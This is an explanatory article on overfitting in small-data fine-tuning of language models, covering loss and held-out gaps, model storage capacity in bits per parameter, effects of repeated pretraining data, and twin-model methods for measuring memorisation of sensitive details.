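# Overfitting in small-data fine-tuning of language models: memorisation, data leakage and interpretability

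## Pretraining, fine-tuning, and what underfitting and overfitting mean

Overfitting occurs when a statistical model predicts its own training examples much better than it predicts new examples of the same kind. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, developers train a network on trillions of words of web pages, papers and code. This is far more text than the network can store, and they go through most of it only once, which leaves little room for overfitting. In fine-tuning, they train the network further on a much smaller dataset, often several times over, to give it a skill, a style or a set of rules. The risk of overfitting may be much higher at this stage if the dataset is small.

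### Loss, epochs and held-out data

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, and training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token probability p, the loss at that position is −log p. Certainty costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one tenth costs 2.30. For fine-tuning on a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the loss as a sum over the response:

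L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Dividing the sum by T gives the average loss per token, which is what people usually plot. Some papers instead report the exponential of this average, called perplexity.

The prompt appears only in the condition and adds no terms to the sum, as is usual in fine-tuning. In *s1*, for example, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on questions with worked solutions but computed the loss only on the reasoning and the solutions, so the model was not directly trained to reproduce the questions.

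In each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes the loss and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples in batches of 16, so an epoch took 63 steps and their five epochs took 315.

To find out whether a model has learned anything that carries over to new text, researchers set some examples aside before training and measure the loss on those too. These held-out (or validation) data have to be of the same kind as the training data. Kopiczko and colleagues, for example, drew 1,000 held-out examples at random from the same dataset as their training examples. A mathematics competition used as a benchmark instead tests whether final answers are right, and its problems may look nothing like the training set.

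Training software usually records the loss on each batch just before updating the model on it. During a single pass through the data, each recorded loss is therefore measured on text the model hasn't yet trained on, so the training loss curve behaves almost like a held-out one. Measuring what the model has retained requires scoring the old examples again after training, with the weights frozen.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

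Few developers publish enough to show how the two stages compare in size. The Allen Institute for AI does, so its Olmo 3 models serve as a running example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more that include many long documents. Even here, "one pass" is only roughly true, because the developers deliberately repeated some of the better documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. For SmolLM3, another open model, it gives 8 trillion tokens for the first stage of pretraining alone and 37.5 billion unique tokens for fine-tuning.

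Fine-tuning comes in three main kinds, and Olmo 3 went through all of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers supply prompts with example answers and minimise the loss given above, which is the same objective as in pretraining but applied to different text.

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 prompts, taking the better response from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model of the same family. They trained for one epoch and found that stopping early was important for good results.

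In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ettinger and colleagues had roughly 100,000 prompts for this. They later extended the run of their largest model from 750 steps to 2,300, with more epochs over the same prompts, and performance had not fully levelled off when they stopped. Many passes over a small dataset are mainly a concern in supervised fine-tuning, because in reinforcement learning the model writes new answers each time a prompt recurs.

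Developers also combine these methods in different orders. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that went through supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples, then reinforcement learning, then a larger supervised stage, then reinforcement learning again.

Fine-tuning methods also differ in how much of the network they change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of the network's weight matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned version is W + BA, where B is d by r, A is r by k, and r is small, such as 16. Only B and A change in training. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. A correction this small should have less room for storing examples, but it can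 still greatly reduce the training loss. It is less clear whether models learn as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites one comparison in which the two performed about equally on long reasoning, and another in which a model trained with LoRA did not learn to correct itself, though the second used a very small model and synthetic data.

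### Reading the gap

The table below uses invented numbers for a model fine-tuned on a small dataset. Both losses are per-token averages, measured with the weights frozen at the end of each epoch.

| Epoch | Training loss | Held-out loss | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.60 | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
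| 4 | 0.38 | 1.34 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.53 | 1.36 |

The generalization gap is held-out loss minus training loss. After one epoch, the gap is tiny and both losses are still falling, so the model is underfit. It could still learn more from the data, and it predicts new examples about as well as those it trained on. Even a very capable pretrained model can be underfit in this sense, because there was so much text to learn from.

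By epoch 5 the model is overfit. Its training loss of 0.17 means that it typically assigns a probability of about 84 per cent to each correct token in the training examples, compared with about 22 per cent in new examples.

When overfitting begins depends partly on how it is defined. If it means a training loss well below the held-out loss, the model is already overfit at epoch 3, although its held-out loss is the lowest of the run. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, instead date it to the first epoch in which perplexity on held-out data rises, which here would be epoch 4. Early stopping would select the model saved at epoch 3, called the best-validation checkpoint. That model already has a gap of 0.51 between its training and held-out losses, so early stopping limits overfitting without necessarily preventing it. Even at epoch 5, when the model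 is badly overfit, its held-out loss is lower than it was before fine-tuning, so it still predicts new examples of this kind better than the model it started from.

### Four things that "overfitting" can refer to

People use "overfitting" to mean a gap between training and held-out loss, memorisation of particular examples, worse performance on a task, or leakage of training data. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

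The gap is an average over many tokens, so a model might store one repeated phone number from a corpus of trillions of tokens with no visible effect on its average loss. Tirumala and colleagues offer broader evidence that memorisation can come before overfitting. They trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) and counted a token as memorised if the model's top prediction matched it. Larger models generally memorised a larger share of a Wikipedia dataset before the held-out perplexity began to rise. This count is too broad here because it includes tokens any competent reader could guess. Completing "the capital of France is" does not show that a model remembers one particular page. Unintended memorisation is a narrower notion, defined as the information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern of the data explains.

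Performance and loss can diverge because loss measures token-by-token agreement with one reference text. A correct solution that takes an unexpected route therefore scores badly on loss but would get full marks in an exam. Kopiczko and colleagues report runs in which held-out loss rose while accuracy on reasoning benchmarks improved. Performance can also fall for reasons that have little to do with repetition. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 100,000 mathematics examples from an existing collection, and its average score across benchmarks fell from 49.9 to 32.3 per cent. They attribute the drop to the quality of the worked solutions.

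Leakage concerns what other people can learn about the training data from the finished model, and it takes two main forms. Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data by interacting with it. Membership inference means judging from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. This can do harm even if the model outputs no copied text. For example, if a model was trained on the records of one clinic's patients, knowing that a person's record was in the training set reveals that the person was a patient there.

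Extracting a long, unpredictable string from a model is good evidence that the model memorised it. Failing to extract a string is weaker evidence that the model did not memorise it, since a model may hold information that no one has managed to extract.

### What counts as small, and what counts as many

The number of supervised examples in published recipes varies by a factor of more than two thousand. Kopiczko and colleagues collected the epoch counts for several of these recipes, and the last column of the table below multiplies epochs by examples.

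| Model | Supervised examples | Epochs | Examples processed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | about 2.27 million | 2 | about 4.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 800,000 | 2 to 3 | 1.6 to 2.4 million |
| s1 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| LIMO | 800 | 15 | 12,000 |

The DeepSeek-R1 figure is for its larger supervised stage and comes from a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Older accounts of LIMO give 817 examples, but a new dataset and an updated paper replaced the first version in July 2025, according to the page for GAIR-NLP's *LIMO*.

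The small recipes are short in absolute terms. LIMO's fifteen epochs amount to well under one per cent of the examples processed for Olmo 3, and the s1 run took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. These recipes are distinctive in how often they repeat each example. Training on s1 passed over each example five times, in a dataset of 4.7 million tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining text is more than a million times as long.

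Both teams expected a small number of well-chosen examples to be enough. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their thousand questions from a pool of 59,000, and Ye and colleagues filtered theirs from tens of millions. Ye and colleagues argue that the examples mostly draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. In a comparison that fits this view, they fine-tuned two models of the same size and architecture on the same 800 examples. The model with better pretraining data scored 63.3 per cent on a mathematics competition, while the older model scored only 9.2 per cent. If they are right, a small dataset can be enough to change what a model does, even though it is small enough for the model to memorise.

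Epoch counts are only a rough guide to repetition, though. Ettinger and colleagues say they chose two epochs "to avoid overfitting", but a single epoch of their dataset already contains some prompts up to sixteen times, each time with a different worked answer. Kopiczko and colleagues also point out that such reports usually give the number of epochs as a recipe detail, without testing alternatives. None of the counts in the table is enough to show that a model is overfit, which requires comparing its training and held-out losses.

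### Inside the network

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between its input and its output. As a network processes text, each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are called activations. A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning, but some directions in the space of activations do, and researchers call these directions features. For example, one direction might correspond to French text, so that an activation extends further along it when the token belongs to a French sentence. Researchers look for features because outputs alone can be a poor guide to how a model produced them. One model may work out an answer that another recalls, and the difference may show only on questions nobody has tested. Knowing which features a model uses gives researchers a better chance of predicting how it will respond to such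 questions, and perhaps of noticing a hidden flaw before it does damage.

Most of what this research has found comes from underfit models. Pretrained language models are underfit for the reasons already given, and the simplified networks that researchers build to study features in isolation have often been underfit by design. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) write that their earlier work on such networks was limited to the "infinite-data, underfitting regime", in which there is no fixed set of examples to memorise. They add that researchers have little understanding of what happens inside an overfit network. A language model fine-tuned for fifteen epochs on 800 examples may be overfit, and people increasingly want to look inside such models to check what the fine-tuning has done, which raises the question of whether findings from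 underfit models still hold for overfit ones.

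## How much text a model can store, and how much it is trained on

The idea that fine-tuning puts a model into a new regime depends on pretrained models being underfit. People usually argue that they are by comparing the amount of text in the training set with the amount a model can store, both of which can be measured in bits.

### Measuring what a model has stored

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model assigns a passage x the probability p(x), a standard coding method can encode the passage in about −log₂ p(x) bits, so predictable passages take few bits. This number of bits is the loss summed over the passage, multiplied by 1.44 to convert it to bits.

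Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, build their definition of unintended memorisation on this. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. An example's memorised bits are what the trained model saves beyond the reference:

m(x) = max(0, log₂ p_trained(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

The reference model can't predict a random ten-digit phone number better than chance, so encoding the number with it takes 33 bits. If encoding it with the trained model takes only 3 bits, the trained model has memorised 30. The last word of "the capital of France is Paris" takes almost no bits under either model, so it counts for about zero. The measure depends on the reference model, and a weak one makes ordinary knowledge look like memorisation.

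Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on strings of random tokens. These strings have no general pattern to learn, so every bit a model saves over a uniform guess is information about one particular string. A token from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits, so a string of 64 tokens carries 704. As they enlarged the dataset, the total number of memorised bits grew and then levelled off at the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. The mean was 3.51 for models trained in bf16 (a 16-bit number format) and 3.83 in fp32 (32-bit), so doubling the bits in each weight raised storage by only 9 per cent. The version presented at ICML in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the figure of 3.6.

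They also trained models on real text, with datasets of increasing size. The models memorised until their capacity was full, after which unintended memorisation fell and generalisation began. Held-out loss followed a pattern called double descent, in which it falls, rises and then falls again, and the turn came where the dataset outgrew the model's capacity. A plausible reason is that a model without room for each example separately does better by encoding what the examples share. (The same ratio of data to capacity enters their law for how well membership inference works.)

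### The arithmetic

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Developers train models of this size on about 15 trillion tokens. The table below assumes that each token carries 2.6 bits of information, equivalent to a loss of 1.8 nats, though the true figure varies with the text and the model. The last column is for a LoRA adapter with 20 million parameters, which would hold 72 million bits if adapters also stored 3.6 bits per parameter.

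| Dataset | Tokens | Bits | Compared with the 8B model's capacity | Compared with the adapter's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples of 500 tokens | 500,000 | 1.3 million | 1/22,000 | 1/55 |
| A dataset as long as s1's | 4.7 million | 12 million | 1/2,400 | 1/6 |
| All of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data | 45 billion | 117 billion | 4 times | 1,600 times |
| Pretraining text | 15 trillion | 39 trillion | 1,350 times | 540,000 times |

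These numbers limit the generalization gap in pretraining. If the 8B model used its entire capacity to store particular examples and kept none for grammar or common facts, it would save 28.8 billion bits over 15 trillion tokens. That is about 0.002 bits per token, or a gap of roughly 0.0013 nats in loss. A model this size can't be noticeably overfit to the corpus as a whole, however long the training lasts.

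The thousand examples, however, fit easily, and would do so even if each token carried far more than the assumed 2.6 bits. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries 17 bits, and half a million such tokens would take up only 1/3,400 of the model's capacity.

The size of the dataset matters here, not whether it is used for fine-tuning. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data (third row) would not fit into an 8B model even at one bit per token, so a large supervised stage may resemble pretraining more than it resembles LIMO.

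### How far to trust the constant

An adapter acts on the output through a frozen network, so it might store less per parameter than a full model does. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested this with random strings in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. When they fine-tuned every weight of a model with 2.2 million parameters, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier fp32 figure. LoRA adapters on the same model stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. Adapters covering all the matrices adapted in the study stored 2.4 bits per parameter at rank 1 and 3.4 at rank 16. At about equal size, adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored one and a half times as much as adapters on the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

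They then tried rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. These adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the figure was still rising when training stopped. At 2 bits per parameter, the 20-million-parameter adapter holds 40 million bits, and the thousand examples take up 1/31 of that instead of 1/55. Applying the constant to adapters therefore somewhat overestimates their capacity, but the conclusion still holds for a dataset of this size. A dataset as long as s1's would use about 30 per cent of the adapter's capacity, leaving much less to spare.

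The constant comes from models trained from scratch with far fewer than 8 billion parameters. Other methods give different values. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that found models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applies the estimator of Morris and colleagues to facts about synthetic people and gets 2.5 to 3.3 bits per parameter for 16-bit models.

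*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports the lowest figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. Its networks had two layers, read four tokens and had to give one random label for each input, whereas those of Morris and colleagues predicted every token of a string. Any of these differences might account for the lower figure. But even at 0.785 bits per parameter, an 8B model could store 6.3 billion bits, and the thousand examples would fill 1/4,800 of that capacity. The pretraining text would also exceed the model's capacity by a wider margin. The comparison would fail only if large models stored information very differently from small ones, which is possible but has little evidence behind it.

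A more serious problem is that a model with room to memorise doesn't necessarily do so. Song and Ye also trained their networks on division modulo a prime number, holding out half of the possible problems. Some of the smaller networks had room for well over the whole training set and still generalised at once. Larger ones memorised the training problems first and only later learned the rule. Song and Ye explain this by whether a network is faster at learning the rule or at memorising. They measured how many epochs a network needed to learn the rule, and how many it needed to fit an equal amount of random labels. The network size at which memorisation became faster roughly predicted the size at which delayed generalisation began, although it was an overestimate. Memorisation took fewer epochs when the dataset was smaller relative to capacity. A fine-tuning set that fills 1/22,000 of a model's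 capacity would be among the fastest to memorise, if results from such small networks carry over at all.

A model may use very little of its capacity. Tan and colleagues added a 2.2-million-parameter adapter to a Qwen2.5 model and trained it for three epochs on 2,000 three-digit addition problems. By their estimates for Qwen2.5, such an adapter can store at least 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to its training examples. The base model already solved 77 per cent of such problems, so memorising could improve little. Examples full of names, dates or account numbers would leave far more to memorise.

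### A pretrained model is not an empty store

The arithmetic treats the model's whole capacity as free, but pretraining has already used some, perhaps most, of it. A model can be underfit and still have no spare capacity. If it has used its capacity on patterns that recur throughout the corpus and stored almost nothing about individual documents, its training and held-out losses will be similar. Anything such a model learns in fine-tuning has to displace something it has already stored.

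Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show this happening in very small models. They pretrained transformers on a mix of English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. To preserve the models' existing abilities, they added a penalty for changing predictions on text that the models had generated themselves. The lightly trained model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, and how much it lost depended on the strength of the penalty. Among models pretrained to the same loss, larger ones forgot less.

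The heavily trained model had only 6 million parameters, so it is uncertain where a large model would reach this point. The 8B model in the table received about 1,900 tokens per parameter, well below 17,000. However, Marek and colleagues note that developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

A full model still seems able to store new data. The 2.2-million-parameter model that stored 3.95 bits per parameter had been pretrained on Wikipedia text, yet it stored about as much new data as a model trained from scratch, presumably by overwriting what it had learned. Tan and colleagues also compared adapters on this model with adapters on a randomly initialised copy. Once they let training adjust the scale of the random model's output, most adapters stored only 2 to 7 per cent more on it than on the pretrained one. So the thousand examples will probably fit whether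 or not the model is full. In a full model they would overwrite some older knowledge, but very little by this count.

### Repetition within pretraining

The 8B model's 28.8 billion bits could store 11 billion tokens word for word, which is less than a thousandth of the corpus but as long as tens of thousands of novels. An underfit model therefore has plenty of room for passages that occur many times, such as licences, famous speeches and boilerplate. Morris and colleagues had to remove duplicates from their text to get clean measurements. Even then, their models memorised some examples, especially those with rare words, much more than others.

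Models remember text much less well when they see it only once. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens without repeats and compared its loss on text from earlier in the run with its loss on unseen text. The advantage for earlier text was largest about 150 million tokens after the model had trained on it and mostly disappeared between 1 and 5 billion tokens. By the end of a 15-trillion-token run, nearly all the text is more than 5 billion tokens back. If larger models forget over a similar number of tokens, fine-tuning for several epochs on 500,000 tokens repeats each example long before the model would have forgotten it.

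According to Zuo and colleagues, most developers trained for one epoch before 2024, but many now repeat their best data because there isn't enough of it. They report that the Olmo 3 developers cap repetition at four to seven passes, that Phi-4 gained from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data, and that SmolLM2's results levelled off early when its developers repeated mathematics data for around ten epochs. A common rule of thumb, from a 2023 study led by Niklas Muennighoff, is that repeating data for up to four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh data.

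Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, put a price on repetition. They take a model trained for several epochs on U unique tokens, D tokens in total counting repeats, and find how many fresh tokens, U_eq, would have given the same loss in one epoch. The value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

If four epochs on 1 billion tokens are as good as one epoch on 3.4 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens were worth 2.4 billion fresh ones, and η is 0.8. In experiments with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token repeated in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four to five epochs when the total training budget was up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when it was 300. When Chai and Xiong kept the corpus fixed and enlarged the model, the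 best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.

Too many repeats can also make a model worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare ended with a higher held-out loss than a single epoch on the same data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports similar overfitting in 300-million-parameter models trained for many epochs on 200 million tokens. The scaling law from the 2023 study can't represent this, because under that law repeats lose value but never do harm, and most of the runs that overfit were excluded when it was fitted.

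So some pretrained models are overfit, at least small ones trained on very little data, but the large models that people fine-tune are far from it. Chai and Xiong found that how much worse repeated data is than fresh data depends on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. This ratio was about 100 in their most extreme runs. It would be about 0.002 for an 8B model trained for five epochs on 15 trillion unique tokens, and 64,000 for the same model fine-tuned for five epochs on the thousand examples. Their formula was fitted to models trained from scratch and can't be trusted that far outside its range, but the size of the difference suggests that repetition in pretraining is a poor guide to repetition in small-data fine-tuning.

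The spacing of repeats matters as well as their number. Zuo and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on a fixed set of mathematics text mixed with varying amounts of web text. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark peaked after about 30 epochs with a little web text between repeats, and after about 175 with more. Small-data fine-tuning usually includes no other text, so its repeats are as close together as possible.

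### Why longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

More pretraining generally improves an underfit base model, but the benefit doesn't always survive fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved states of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as the one trained on 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining, a name that is easy to misread because the base model was not overfit and its own scores never fell.

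Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to change. To test this, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. At first, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more pretraining still helps. Later, the improvements become small while the damage keeps growing, and eventually more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse. With larger updates, this happens after less pretraining.

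A simple linear model shows how this could come about. Suppose a two-layer network has to learn a d-by-d matrix, and training picks up its components in order of strength, σ₁ first, then σ₂ and so on. Learning component n reduces the loss by σₙ². But the network now carries that component in its weights, and noise of variance γ² in both layers disturbs it, adding about 2dγ²σₙ to the loss. The net change in the noisy network's loss is therefore at least

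(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

This is positive once σₙ falls below 2dγ². Late in training, each new component is a minor detail that improves the base model slightly but adds to what the noise can damage.

The effect is less consistent in real models. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, far fewer tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B received. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides some independent evidence for the effect, finding that longer pretraining could make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

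Researchers also dispute whether the number of tokens is the real cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so later saved states differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in amount of text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this decay is what makes models fragile. With smaller steps, training can settle in a sharper region, where a slight change in the weights raises the loss steeply. They estimated sharpness during the pretraining of SmolLM3 and Apertus, two models whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of the run. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in pretraining.

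This is good evidence that the learning rate matters, although Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it is correlational. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides consistent experimental evidence, reporting that a short phase of training designed to reduce sharpness made OLMo2-1B forget less after fine-tuning. But learning-rate decay may not be the full explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in each of their small models and still found that sensitivity grew with the number of tokens. Longer runs on that schedule also spend more steps at low learning rates, so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of decay from that of the number of tokens. Limited capacity, as in the experiments of Marek and colleagues, could add to the effect in very small models.

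The fine-tuning method also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that OLMo-1B degraded less from long pretraining when some pretraining text was mixed into the fine-tuning data, or when the training objective changed gradually. Rofin and colleagues compared models fine-tuned to the same training loss at different learning rates. Models trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their activations had moved further from the base model's. The amount of disturbance therefore depended on more than how much the models had learned from the fine-tuning data. A dataset that takes up 1/22,000 of a model's capacity could still change much more than 1/22,000 of what the model does.

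## How repeated passes over a small dataset lead to memorisation

A language model has ample capacity to memorise a small fine-tuning set, but that capacity doesn't determine how much it will memorise, or when. Experiments that follow a training run from start to finish mostly find that the model first learns what the examples have in common. After that, further training can lower the loss only by fitting what is peculiar to each example.

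### The order of learning

Wrong labels make this order easy to see, because a model can reproduce them only by memorising them. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on four-digit additions, some of which had wrong answers. One training example gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000 the models answered nearly all the mislabelled problems correctly, although the training data never contained those correct answers. They later switched to the wrong answers from the training data. At the end of training they reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still solved nearly all the new problems.

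Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, found a similar order when they fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller model, to label names in text. They shuffled up to half of the labels. Scores on the training and validation sets rose quickly together, then stayed flat for several epochs. After that, the training score rose again and the validation score fell, as the model memorised the wrong labels. A network with the same architecture but random starting weights had no flat stretch, so pretraining seems to separate the two phases. When all the labels were correct, the validation score didn't fall however long they trained.

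In pretraining, the phases are harder to tell apart. According to *Don't Forget!* (2026), loss flattens at about the same step for passages that models end up memorising and for comparable passages that they don't, and performance on a grammar benchmark levels off at the same time.

### Comparing a model with its twin

Ordinary fine-tuning data has no wrong labels to show when memorisation begins. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, get round this by training two models. They split a dataset at random into equal halves and fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on each half, with the same settings. For text in the first half, the first model is the target and the second is its reference, or twin. The target reference advantage (TRA) of a token is the log-probability the target gives it minus the log-probability the twin gives it:

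TRAₜ(x) = log p_target(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log p_twin(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose the token is part of a phone number, and the target gives it a probability of 0.9 while the twin gives it 0.01. The TRA is log(0.9/0.01), or 4.5 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. The twin has learned the general form of phone numbers but was never trained on this one. If the token is instead part of a common phrase, and has a probability of 0.6 under the target and 0.55 under the twin, its TRA is only 0.09, because the twin learned to predict it nearly as well from the other half of the data.

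Morris and colleagues also subtract a reference model's prediction when they measure unintended memorisation. But if the reference has only a general knowledge of the language, everything the target model learned about the fine-tuning task looks like memorisation. Using a twin that learned the same task as the reference model removes this task learning from the measure.

The expected TRA of a training example, averaged over all the tokens that the training loss covers, equals the expected generalization gap. An example's average TRA is the twin's loss on it minus the target's loss on it. Only the target trained on the example, so this is a held-out loss minus a training loss. The two models had the same settings and were assigned their halves of the data at random, so their held-out losses are the same on average, and the expected difference is the target's expected generalization gap. A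 model with a training loss of 0.71 and a held-out loss of 1.22 has a gap of 0.51, and on average its training tokens would have a TRA of 0.51.

Unlike the generalisation gap as usually reported, TRA can also be computed for a few tokens at a time. Ten digits with a TRA of 4.5 each would raise the average over an 800-token essay by less than 0.06, so a model could memorise a phone number and still have a small generalisation gap.

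A more direct method is to train many models with and without a given example and compare them. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) used 400 models for this. TRA estimates the same quantity with two models, though a single pair gives a noisy estimate. TRA also needs little enough compute to use during training, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues base a penalty on it.

### Three testbeds

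Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on three kinds of data. Most of the models came from Pythia, a family of open research models, and had 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

| Testbed | Training data | What the model might memorise | How they test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Student essays, with invented personal details in place of the real ones | Names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details | Score the detail in its context, cut so that the model can't copy it from earlier in the essay |
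| APEX | Synthetic files on job applicants, with a request to extract contact details | The applicant's email, phone number and address | Remove the file and give only the applicant's name and application number |
| MedCase | Published clinical cases, each with an invented patient identifier | The diagnosis that goes with the identifier | Remove the case and give only the identifier |

In APEX and MedCase, a model can do well in training by reading the file or the case, but it has to rely on memory when that text is removed.

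They scored memorisation in four ways: TRA, the probability of the sensitive text, the same probability adjusted for how predictable each position is to the model, and the rank of the true value among decoys. For each score, they measured how often a detail from the training data outranks one from held-out data, then rescaled the result so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

### Training past the best-validation checkpoint

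Memorisation kept rising well after validation loss reached its minimum. In the typical run, it levelled off at about ten times the epoch with the lowest validation loss. For example, if validation loss was lowest at epoch 3, memorisation would rise until about epoch 30.

The clearest comparison covers 35 combinations of dataset size and task difficulty. For each, the target model was trained once to the best-validation checkpoint and once for longer. At the best-validation checkpoint, it gave the secret values 2.6 times the probability it gave unseen ones, and this rose to 112 times after longer training. Longer training worsened memorisation of the secrets in 32 or 33 of the 35 cases, depending on the measure. Measures that averaged over every token in the example showed a difference in only 23 or 24.

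The benefit of early stopping depends on the data. In APEX, where the training loss covers only the contact details, memorisation stayed flat until the best-validation epoch and rose afterwards, whereas in the essays it rose from the start. Most of an essay is ordinary prose, and while the model keeps learning from that prose over several epochs, it also trains on the personal details again in each one. Small differences in validation loss can also matter. In two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, validation loss differed by less than 0.02 between the first and second epochs, but memorisation differed by about a factor of two.

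### Rules of graded difficulty

If a model memorises what it can't work out, harder tasks should lead to more memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this by changing only the answer that the model has to give. They kept the applicant files identical, but asked for a "portal number" computed from six items in the file, such as the minute of submission and the number of the recruiter's queue. The file never states the rule. There were five versions:

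| Level | How the portal number is computed | Did the models learn it? | Best-validation epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A code looked up from the job role, followed by the minute of submission | Yes | 15 to 53 |
| 2 | Four digits copied from the file, each shifted by a fixed amount | No | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | Two sums of several items, keeping the last two digits of each | No | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 167 × minute + 1103 × queue + 1667 × source code, keeping the last four digits | No | 1 to 10 |
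| 5 | A longer weighted sum using all six items, keeping the last four digits | No | 1 to 10 |

They trained models of 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters on 1,000 applicants for 150 epochs. After every epoch, they tested whether each model had learned the rule by giving it the files of new applicants, and tested what it had memorised by giving it only the names and application numbers of applicants from the training set.

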